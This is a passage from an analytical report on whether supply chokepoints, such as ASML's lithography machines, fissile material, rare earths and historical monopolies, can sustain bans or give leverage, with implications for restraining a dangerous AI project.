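The model assumes that prices elsewhere stay the same when the holder cuts someone off. This is reasonable for one small target, but if the holder cut off everyone at once, they would all compete for the remaining 10 per cent and most would go without. That would work well for hurting many economies but less well for stopping a project, because a single determined outsider could outbid the rest for the small amount it needs.

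A holder can make up for a weak chokepoint by threatening to cut off several things at once, such as loans, trade and machinery. Clayton and colleagues find that joint threats are stronger because the target loses more by refusing. But they help only with persuasion, since a country that has lost its foreign loans can still build the forbidden thing if it has the parts.

### The Dutch test

The best evidence on whether a chokepoint produces leverage comes from talks between the United States and the Netherlands in 2022–2024. Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, spent a few weeks researching the talks for *Challenges to Chokepoints* and interviewing senior former officials from both governments who had taken part. Dylan chose the Dutch company ASML as a "most likely" case because it makes every EUV machine and has only one competitor,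 Nikon, in the previous generation, DUV immersion machines. If ASML gives the Dutch no leverage over a great power, lesser chokepoints probably won't help other countries either.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of 11 types of its own chip-making equipment and asked its allies to do the same. The Dutch had controlled EUV exports since 2019, so their talks with the United States concerned the older machines, which China was still buying. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and in June the Dutch began to require licences for the most advanced immersion machines. But in September they issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024.

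ASML reportedly sent 21 machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of its immersion machine sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023. The year between the deal and the last shipments gave China a chance to stock up.

Washington then extended its controls. In October 2023 it claimed jurisdiction over some less advanced ASML machines if they contained any American parts. The Dutch revoked licences for the advanced models in January 2024 and aligned their rules with the American ones that September. In December the United States added the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology or software.

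Dylan thinks some of this only looks like Dutch leverage. American officials did publicly describe their October 2022 restrictions as a "down payment" to bring allies along, and the Dutch got a slow timetable. But the United States would not have imposed those restrictions unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chip production, and the two sides had agreed on the timetable in advance. One former American official called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table".

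Dylan therefore asked why the Americans waited to use it. They waited mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances and preferred to work with allies rather than coerce them. Some also worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. No former US official cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay.

The explanation is that ASML itself depends on American technology. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and their light source comes from its subsidiary in San Diego. The Dutch could have hurt the United States by stopping deliveries, but this would have wrecked ASML, and Washington could then have retaliated through finance or security.

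Dylan concludes that a middle power must meet three conditions to have real leverage. It must control a chokepoint that the leading powers cannot easily replace. Losing access must harm the leading power more than it harms the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand escalation, in the same supply chain or elsewhere, for as long as the dispute matters. The Netherlands met only the first condition.

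This is one case, and Dylan doesn't give the number of interviews, which was probably small. The interviewees' silence about retaliation is also weaker evidence than it seems. People rarely mention a threat that nobody made, and an ally's goodwill matters more when that ally is home to ASML, so concern for the alliance may have included some respect for Dutch leverage. The answer might have been different with a more hostile Dutch government, or an American one that cared less about allies. The account of ASML's dependence on American technology is the stronger part of the argument, since it doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

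The Dutch failure to influence Washington is also weak evidence about whether the two governments could deny machines to China. They have apparently kept EUV machines out of China, with one possible exception. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) report in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that the US Commerce Department told ASML in June it suspects one machine got past the ban.

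### Why a ban is harder than a threat

Most of this literature is about bargaining. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence in terms of gaining "a bargaining advantage". Bargaining ends once the other side concedes, but a ban on an activity has to keep working.

China bargained successfully with rare earths in 2025. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) recounts that the United States extended its chip controls to foreign affiliates on 29 September and that China responded ten days later with licensing rules for rare earths. The two governments then met in Busan, South Korea, and tentatively agreed to suspend their measures for one year. Over the year, according to CFR's *weaponizing interdependence*, Beijing persuaded Washington to roll back tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions. China probably met all three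 of Dylan's conditions. But the episode is discouraging for anyone hoping that chip controls would restrain AI, since Washington traded away part of its own chokepoint to relieve pressure from China's.

A successful threat also costs the holder little money because the holder never has to carry it out, whereas a ban costs it sales every year. The better the ban works, the harder it is for the people paying for it to see its benefit.

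A government that wants a concession can also choose a target that depends on it heavily, whereas a ban has to hold against every outsider at once, including the richest, the most self-sufficient and the one that wants the project most. A 90 per cent success rate would be excellent for diplomatic threats but too low for a ban. If 20 outsiders wanted the project and denial had an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each of them, the chance of stopping them all would be about 12 per cent.

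This difference grows over time as targets develop alternatives. After Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own industry (Bennett School, 2026). Europe diversified, at considerable cost, after Russia cut its gas supplies (Wood, 2026, *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*). Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by doing more research at home. This gradual loss of leverage hardly matters to a holder who wants one concession this month, but it could defeat a ban that has to last for decades.

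Holders can slow the erosion of their chokepoints by demanding less. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, a powerful country can gain by credibly limiting its demands, because others then have less reason to pay for alternatives. If a holder used its chokepoint only to enforce one narrow ban, and never to win tariff cuts or votes at the United Nations, most outsiders would have little reason to replace it. The exception would be an outsider that wanted to pursue the banned project.

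## Fissile material as the model case

The longest-running attempt to hold back outsiders who want a banned project is the control of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. The United States and Britain began it in 1944. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Chokepoint control is probably only part of the explanation, because many of the other countries could make the material themselves.

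### Why the material is the hard part

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90 per cent. Raising the share, which is called enrichment, takes a specialised plant. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then separate it from the used fuel.

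People often forget how much depends on obtaining fissile material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, warned that dozens of countries could soon build a bomb "if they have the required fissile material". The political scientist Sagan found that others left out this condition when they repeated the warning. A study from the US National Defense University reported that 35 or 40 nations were believed to know how to acquire nuclear weapons, and the Austrian government changed "know-how" to "technical capability".

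### Buying up the world's uranium

The first chokepoint was the ore. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to gain control of uranium and thorium outside their own countries' territory. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The most important source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which had far richer ore than any other known deposit. Belgium agreed that September to sell the mine's output to the two allies. By the end of 1945 Groves estimated that the Trust's partners controlled about 97 per cent of the uranium coming from known producing countries.

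Groves told senior officials in 1945 that the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he thought it had little usable uranium. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the scientific side of the American effort, guessed three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The 97 per cent figure was accurate enough, but it covered only mines that were already working, most of them chosen because their ore was cheap to use. Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, and a government that doesn't care about cost can use much poorer ore. The Soviet Union mined it in Central Asia, eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, often with forced labour. It also seized more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany. A leading Soviet weapons scientist later recalled that this find had saved about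 a year, so the shortage was real, though the time saved was far less than Groves's 20 years.

The United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the plan failed. After 1949 there was little point in trying to own all the ore, so the remaining option was to control the plants and equipment that turn ore into weapons material.

### How the controls work

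The present system rests on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return they can buy reactors, fuel and other civilian technology, which makes the treaty a very large system of conditional supply.

The checks, called safeguards, work like a financial audit. A country declares its nuclear sites, describes their design and reports how much material each one holds. Inspectors then visit, count and measure the material, and leave seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. To decide how thoroughly to inspect, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. This accounting threshold allows for waste, so it isn't a measure of how much a particular weapon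 needs. Each type of material also has a timeliness goal, which is how soon inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity has gone missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
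| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Ordinary safeguards cover what a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme alongside its declared one, and the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and information. Countries can choose whether to accept it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets the export rules. India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporting countries formed the group in response. Its 48 member governments agree to sell reactors, enrichment equipment and similar items only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Since 1992 they have also controlled exports of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as some machine tools.

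The group's rules are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own export laws, and the members decide by consensus. In 2008 they exempted India from the safeguards condition after the United States pressed for it, although India had never joined the NPT. Individual suppliers can set stricter conditions than the group's. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enriching uranium and separating plutonium in exchange for nuclear cooperation with the United States, but the agreement lets the Emirates ask for new terms if a neighbour gets a better deal.

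### Kemp's case against relying on supply

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, thinks the chokepoint disappeared decades ago. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied the gas centrifuge, now the most common machine for enriching uranium. He concluded that nearly every country could now build the basic design, which dates from the 1960s, without foreign help or any material that export controls cover.

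The evidence comes from the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and from once-secret studies by the American and British governments. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the research also included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, where he says that 13 of the 20 built their enrichment facilities without outside help.

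American policy had developed around much larger plants. K-25, which the Manhattan Project built in Tennessee, covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used about three times as much electricity as Detroit. In a 2025 lecture, Kemp said K-25 could produce enough material for about 20 weapons a year. A centrifuge plant with the same capacity would fit in a school gymnasium and use about as much electricity as an office building. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) includes a passage, credited to the 2014 study, about a plant that could produce enough material for one bomb a year. According to that passage, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build the plant for as little as $20 million, and a single diesel generator could power it.

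Small plants are also hard to find. They need no special building, give off little heat and release almost nothing that sensors could detect. Kemp estimates that American intelligence took 16 years to discover Libya's centrifuge programme, 21 years to discover China's and 34 years to accept that the Soviet Union had centrifuge plants at all. North Korea revealed its own programme after 26 years. Countries needed about two years of research on average to produce a usable centrifuge. Australia's programme was the slowest on record, at about six years, and it never employed more than six people.

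Kemp dates the disappearance of the barrier to the 1970s and 1980s. The centrifuge had not changed, but ordinary engineering had advanced enough to build it. The American officials who first tried to control the machine had reason to expect this. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a declassified contractor's report, more than fifty years old, which judged that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The United States still tried to keep centrifuges from other countries. The Archive also recounts how American occupation authorities in West Germany blocked a sale of centrifuges to Brazil in the early 1950s, although the machines would have needed many years to produce enough material for a weapon.

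Kemp has strong evidence about what countries have done, but it is a weaker guide to what any country could do. Many of the successful programmes were in countries such as Italy, Sweden and Australia, which already had plenty of engineers. The two-year average also covers only research, after which a country would still have to build the plant, run it reliably and turn the product into a weapon. But even if a country needed several times as long, the delay would be far too short for a restraint that has to last for generations.

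### What the controls still do

Kemp wants to keep export controls. According to Nextgov, he thinks they still limit the spread of better centrifuges and other routes to the bomb. Jenkins adds that a country without suppliers has to develop the technology itself and spend time finding out why its machines fail.

Developing a working centrifuge programme can take a very long time. Iran started its programme in 1985, by Kemp's dates, and announced its first reactor-grade enriched uranium in 2006. War with Iraq and a negotiated pause account for some of those 21 years, but Iran also had foreign help that most of the countries Kemp counts as successful did without. Libya bought centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan but never built a working plant with them. In 2003 American and British officials arranged for a ship carrying parts for the programme to be stopped,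 and Libya gave up the programme two months later. Kemp told MIT News that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed mainly because their institutions could not run a research programme, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

Controls can also expose a programme, because a buyer who needs foreign parts has to contact foreign sellers. The United States discovered Iran's centrifuge work in about 1991 by watching people connected with it and with Pakistan's programme, not by detecting the machines. A programme that builds everything at home leaves no trail of contacts with foreign sellers.

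Several statistical studies have tried to measure how much supply affects proliferation. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if another country had given them sensitive help, such as weapons material or the plants to make it. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation and found that even peaceful assistance raised the risk of proliferation, especially for countries facing military threats. By contrast, Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and make sanctions more costly.

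Kroenig's result is probably the most relevant because it concerns the items that suppliers most want to deny, but it is still a correlation. Suppliers choose whom to help, and a country that can persuade France or China to share a sensitive plant may also be unusually determined. These studies measure the effect of receiving help, which is only indirect evidence of what refusal prevents. If Kemp is right about the 1970s and 1980s, early cases will also exaggerate the effect of withholding help now.

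### Why so few countries have the bomb

Supply controls deserve only limited credit for keeping countries from getting nuclear weapons. Kemp's history of the centrifuge includes 20 countries, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so at least 11 of the 20 have none. Something other than an inability to learn uranium enrichment is holding those 11 back today.

Alliances explain some of them. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), found that countries facing military rivals were more likely to pursue weapons and those with a powerful protector were less likely to. Protectors can also make threats, as the United States did in the 1970s when it pressed South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium and made clear that the alliance was at stake. Miller argues in an earlier paper, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation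 Sanctions* (2014), that the fear of American sanctions has deterred dependent countries from starting programmes at all. The best-known sanctions mostly failed because only countries with little to lose went far enough to be punished.

Jenkins counts only nine countries known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining the NPT, and says all but Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. This understates the failures, since North Korea joined in 1985, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But almost 190 other countries have kept to the treaty without a bomb, and most have never seriously tried to build one. Jenkins thinks this is because they prefer a world in which their neighbours don't have one either. Kemp adds that many governments are content to know that they could build a weapon if they needed to.

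Force has a mixed record of stopping nuclear programmes. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Syria apparently never rebuilt its programme, but Iraq started a larger and better hidden one. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the 1981 attack was a large part of the reason.

Supply controls and lack of motive interact, so it is hard to say exactly how much restraint each has produced. A government that expects a bomb to take 15 years, and expects to be caught building it, may never start to want one. A study of motives would then record a lack of interest that supply controls had helped to create. Supply controls probably mattered most in the first few decades and for countries with weak institutions. For industrial countries since about the 1980s, the main restraint has been that they don't want nuclear weapons enough to accept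 the political consequences. That makes the model less promising for restraining a project that offers enormous wealth, which countries would have a stronger motive to pursue.

### Iran

Iran shows what happens when an outsider can already make the material and stops cooperating. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have accumulated uranium enriched to that level. At 60 per cent, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* also reports that this stock would be enough for 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further.

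Before that day, inspectors had personally verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg stockpile. Then Israel attacked, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation in July, agreed to new inspection procedures in September, and cancelled them in November. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again.

By June 2026, the IAEA had regained access to only one of Iran's declared nuclear sites that year, the Bushehr power station. It could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched material. The agency also could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because it had lost access to the centrifuge workshops in February 2021, long before the 2025 attacks. According to Dawn,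 the IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent survived those attacks.

Iran declared an enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. By then inspectors had been away from the bombed sites for 17 months, while the timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month.

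Diplomacy has not restored full monitoring in Iran. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end their war in June 2026, and the head of the IAEA said that Iran's promise not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Council action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China voted against the move and can veto any resolution. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the council imposed a series of sanctions. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that in November Iran refused to discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further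 attacks.

Iran has no known nuclear weapon more than 40 years after it began work on centrifuges. Since it learned to enrich uranium, inspections, sanctions, bombing and its own decisions have held it back, not a shortage of anything a supplier could refuse to sell. The bombing has also weakened the inspections, because it destroyed or badly damaged plants that the IAEA could monitor and left uranium that the agency can't find.

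### What carries over to other inputs

Fissile material scores very differently on the seven criteria for a chokepoint depending on whether an outsider has to buy it or can make it.

| Criterion | If the outsider has to buy | If the outsider can enrich uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | High | High |
| Low substitutability | High | High |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low |
| Excludability | High | Low |
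| Detectability | Fairly high, since purchases leave a trail | Low for a small secret plant |
| Quantifiability | High | High only while inspectors have access |
| Long replacement time | Several years to decades | None left |

The accounting methods should carry over best. Inspectors can count chips or rocket engines, seal them and compare them with a declaration, much as they do with uranium. As with uranium, an audit would only give warning, and somebody would still have to act on it in time. Kemp points out that a large commercial enrichment plant could produce enough material for its first bomb in under two days, before diplomats had met to discuss what inspectors were watching.

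Fissile material has two advantages as a chokepoint that other inputs mostly lack. First, physics sets a minimum amount for a weapon, so a significant quantity means much the same today as it did decades ago, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling. Second, suppliers lose very little by refusing to sell weapons-grade uranium or separated plutonium, because hardly anyone needs them for ordinary business, while chips, rockets and power stations have millions of legitimate users between them.

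Kemp's explanation for why the barrier disappeared applies to any input with a fixed technical requirement, because everyone else's engineering keeps improving. A cutting-edge input that keeps improving may remain a chokepoint for longer, but only if the banned project needs the latest version.

The nuclear system has also survived its failures. Since the NPT took effect, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have all built nuclear weapons, although South Africa later dismantled its own. Each case made the world more dangerous, but the treaty remained in force. A system meant to prevent an irreversible act would have failed permanently with the first case.

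## Mineral processing and how material monopolies have eroded

The Anglo-American attempt to corner uranium failed because ore was common. The strongest mineral chokepoint today is China's dominance of the supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals with very similar chemistry. That dominance comes mainly from refining the metals and making them into magnets, and depends much less on ore.

Magnets account for about 95 per cent of rare-earth consumption by value. The strongest contain neodymium and praseodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to help them withstand heat. Electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors, missiles and data centres use these magnets.

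### Why refining matters more than ore

Rare earths are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, despite the name, but fewer countries can carry out each successive stage of processing. The IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*, published in April 2026, reports that China accounted for 60 per cent of world mining of the four magnet metals in 2024, 91 per cent of refining and 94 per cent of the production of sintered magnets, a high-performance type made by pressing and baking powder. Myanmar mined more than 40 per cent of the world's dysprosium and terbium that year, but it exports the raw material to China for refining, so it has little control over who gets the metal.

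The hardest chemical step is separating the metals from each other. A refinery dissolves the mixture in acid and brings the solution into contact with a solvent that doesn't mix with it. Each metal moves into the solvent slightly more or less readily than its neighbours, so each round changes the proportions a little. Suppose one round multiplies the ratio of one metal to another by 1.5. Going from equal parts to 1,000 parts in one then takes at least

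$$n = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 1.5} \approx 17$$

rounds. If each round multiplied the ratio by 10, three would be enough. Real plants need many more than this minimum, because they have to purify several metals at once. Separating the heavy rare earths, which include dysprosium and terbium, can take up to 40 times as many stages as separating the light ones.

The principle is public, but running a plant takes data and practice that few people outside China have. The IEA lists gaps in knowledge about how particular ores behave during separation, how to bake magnets to an exact specification and how to cut them precisely at speed. Machines for making the metals, alloys and magnets can also cost 5 to 12 times as much outside China and often take two or three times as long to arrive. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for coating magnets with heavy rare earths.

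In December 2023 China announced export controls on the technology for nearly every step from leaching rare-earth ore to finishing magnets. Producers elsewhere will take longer to replace Chinese supply because they must first replace this technology.

China's advantage is partly cost. The operating cost of breaking down the ore chemically can be 2.5 to 10 times as high elsewhere, largely because of stricter environmental rules, more expensive chemicals and energy, and the handling of radioactive waste. A government that didn't care about money or pollution could probably build a supply faster than commercial timetables suggest, but it would still have to learn the techniques.

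### The cut to Japan in 2010

China mined about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2010 and cut its export quota by about 40 per cent that year. In September the Japanese coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. Traders then reported that rare earth shipments to Japan had stopped. Chinese officials denied there was an embargo, and economists still disagree about how far shipments fell. Shipments were moving again within about two months, but the quotas stayed, and prices rose as much as tenfold.

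Japan looked for new supplies of rare earths and cut its demand for them. A company backed by the Japanese government invested about 200 million Australian dollars in Lynas, which mines in Australia and refines in Malaysia. Lynas now has one of the two largest refineries outside China. Japanese manufacturers, working with the government, found ways to use less, and the IEA credits these policies with reducing Japan's total demand by 30 per cent from its 2010 level. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to roughly 60 per cent by the end of the decade.

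Japan, the United States and the European Union also complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the quotas in 2014. China dropped them the next year.

### The licences of 2025

On 4 April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and of magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut production or shut factories temporarily. China then granted enough licences for volumes to recover, but prices outside the country stayed high. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) found European prices up to six times those in China. A year later, the IEA put dysprosium and terbium prices outside China at about five times the Chinese level.

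The largest price gap is for yttrium, which is used in jet engine coatings. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) cites figures from the investment firm Sprott showing that in November 2026, high-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 per kilogram in North America and about $9 in China, a ratio of roughly 185. The April licensing rules still apply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

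China announced much broader rules on 9 October 2025. From December, foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence for products made outside China if listed Chinese materials made up more than 0.1 per cent of their value, or if the makers had used Chinese rare-earth technology, even for sales within a single foreign country. The rules also covered more processing equipment and five more metals, including holmium, which many magnet makers had been adopting in place of the metals restricted in April. A holder can therefore restrict substitutes too, if it also dominates their supply.

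China suspended the October rules that November as part of a truce with the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion of production a year at risk outside China, or almost a tenth of those countries' combined output. This figure measures exposure, not likely loss. The IEA added up the value of the cars, phones, aircraft and other products that contain rare-earth magnets, assuming that China refused the licences. A car missing a few cheap magnets therefore counts as the loss of the car's full price, with no allowance for stockpiles or redesign. The IEA argues that indirect losses could make the total several times larger. But its estimate assumes no substitution, and the German forecasts about gas were wrong because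 they assumed too little. The factory closures of 2025 show only that carmakers could not adapt within weeks.

China has also shown that it can restrict exports selectively. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, reports that in the first half of 2026 China exported magnets freely to most of the world but limited supplies to the United States and, from January, to Japan.

Even so, rare earths would be a poor tool for stopping a single dangerous project. China exported 57,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025, which the IEA says is as much as 6,700 AI data centres contain, or about 8.5 tonnes each. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports that shipments to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August, 13 per cent less than a year earlier. That was still enough for about 60 data centres. A determined government could collect a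 few tonnes from scrapped motors or buy them at any price from a small plant outside China.

### Nitrates, rubber and helium

Older monopolies give a better idea of how long control of a resource lasts once somebody uses it. Before 1914, for example, Chile's nitrates supplied more than half of the world's fixed nitrogen (nitrogen in a form that farmers and explosives makers can use), and taxes on them provided about half of the Chilean government's revenue. High prices and fear that the deposits would run out led chemists to look for an alternative. In 1909 Fritz Haber made ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process, and the chemical company BASF opened the first plant in 1913.

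When the British blockade began in 1914, Germany could already synthesize ammonia, the most difficult part of replacing Chilean nitrate. It still had to turn ammonia into nitrates on a large scale, which BASF was doing by May 1915. Germany thus had a new source of the same chemical nine months after the blockade began and six years after Haber's experiment. A second, much larger ammonia plant opened in 1917. Although Chile had not cut off anyone's supply, its share of the world's fixed nitrogen fell to roughly a tenth by the mid-1930s.

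Rubber supplies have been both restricted gradually and cut off suddenly. British colonies grew about 70 per cent of the world's rubber in 1922, when Britain restricted their exports to raise a very low price. The price rose from under 20 cents a pound to more than a dollar in 1925. Growers in the Dutch East Indies, which had stayed out of the scheme, sold more. American companies recycled old rubber, and the tyre maker Firestone started plantations in Liberia. By the time Britain ended the restrictions in 1928, its colonies' share had fallen to little more than half, mainly because of new sources and partly because buyers economised on rubber.

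When Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies in early 1942, the United States suddenly lost about 90 per cent of its natural rubber supply. The government stretched a stockpile of roughly a year's normal use by rationing tyres and petrol and lowering the speed limit to 35 miles an hour. It also paid for dozens of plants to make synthetic rubber from petroleum and alcohol. Synthetic output grew from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944, about as much as the country had used in a year before the war.

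Synthetic rubber solved the shortage in under three years, and using rubber sparingly gave producers time to develop the supply. As with ammonia, the science already existed, since German chemists had developed the main type of synthetic rubber by the early 1930s. Synthetic rubber has not fully replaced natural rubber, which still has a little under half of the market, partly because aircraft and heavy lorry tyres need it.

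Helium is the closest of these cases to a ban on a single project. In the 1920s the United States produced nearly all of the world's helium, and a 1927 law banned exports without government permission. German engineers had planned to use helium in the airship Hindenburg but had to fill it with hydrogen, which burns. After the Hindenburg caught fire in May 1937 and 36 people died, Congress allowed sales for peaceful purposes. Then Germany annexed Austria, and Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, blocked the shipment to Germany because airships might have military uses. Germany never found another source. Its last large airship flew on hydrogen, carried no paying passengers and was scrapped in 1940.

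Denying Germany helium therefore worked, but probably with a lot of luck. Airships could use hydrogen instead, and passengers accepted the danger until there was a disaster. Aeroplanes were also making airships obsolete, so Germany had little reason to spend heavily on finding helium. The United States remained the dominant helium producer for decades, until Algeria, Qatar and others built large plants.

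### Monopolies that lasted

Famous cases make the erosion of monopolies look faster than it is, because people write more about monopolies that collapsed than about those that lasted. De Beers, founded in South Africa in 1888, controlled 80 to 90 per cent of the world's rough diamonds for most of the twentieth century. It bought other producers' stones, held back stock when demand was weak and sold to a chosen list of dealers. When Zaire started selling independently in 1981, the price of stones like Zaire's collapsed, reportedly because De Beers flooded the market with them. Zaire went back to selling through De Beers two years later. De Beers' share fell below half only in the 2000s, after producers in Russia, Australia and Canada had begun to sell more of their output themselves.

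De Beers used its position to keep prices high, but jewellers' customers could still buy diamonds at those prices. No government considered diamond jewellery vital to its security, but armaments factories needed diamonds for cutting and grinding. During the Second World War, De Beers resisted American requests for a large stockpile. General Electric announced in 1955 that it had made diamonds in a laboratory. Synthetic stones now meet almost all industrial demand, and they ended De Beers's control of that market decades before it lost control of the gem market.

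For decades, Brazil has produced about 90 per cent of the world's niobium, a metal that strengthens steel. Most of it comes from one company, CBMM, which has generally kept prices steady and in 2011 sold minority stakes to groups of its customers from China, Japan and South Korea. Other countries have niobium deposits, but nobody has had much reason to develop them on a scale that would threaten Brazil's dominance.

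| Case | Holder's share at the start | Time from first use to replacement | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrates, Germany, 1914 | Almost 80% of nitrates | 9 months for first supplies, about 3 years for large scale | New source |
| Rubber, British restriction, 1922 | About 70% | 6 years until Britain gave up, with little more than half left | New sources and thrift |
| Rubber, United States, 1942 | About 90% | Under 3 years | Substitute, with thrift to bridge the gap |
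| Helium, German airships | Nearly 100% | Never | Nothing, apart from dangerous hydrogen |
| Industrial diamonds | Most of the world's supply | 10 to 15 years from the wartime dispute | Synthetic diamonds |
| Gem diamonds | 80–90% | About a century of high prices | New mines outside the cartel |
| Niobium | About 90% | Not used for pressure | Not replaced |
| Rare earths, Japan, 2010 | About 97% of mining | Still incomplete | New mines and thrift |

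### Why using a chokepoint wears it out

The table suggests that a monopoly lasts longer when nobody has to fear going without. This may not be the whole explanation, because the two fastest replacements took place during world wars, when governments would pay almost anything. But there is a simple reason to expect it. Replacement pays for outsiders if

$$p \times L \times T > K$$

where $p$ is the chance each year of a year-long cut-off, $L$ is the loss that it would cause, $T$ is the number of years the replacement gives protection, and $K$ is its extra cost.

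The IEA thinks that meeting demand for magnet rare earths outside China from other countries' supplies would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. Suppose a year-long cut-off would really cost only 5 per cent of the $6.5 trillion at risk, or $325 billion. If the new plants gave ten years of protection, the investment would pay as long as the annual chance of a cut-off was above

$$\frac{60}{325 \times 10} \approx 1.8\%$$

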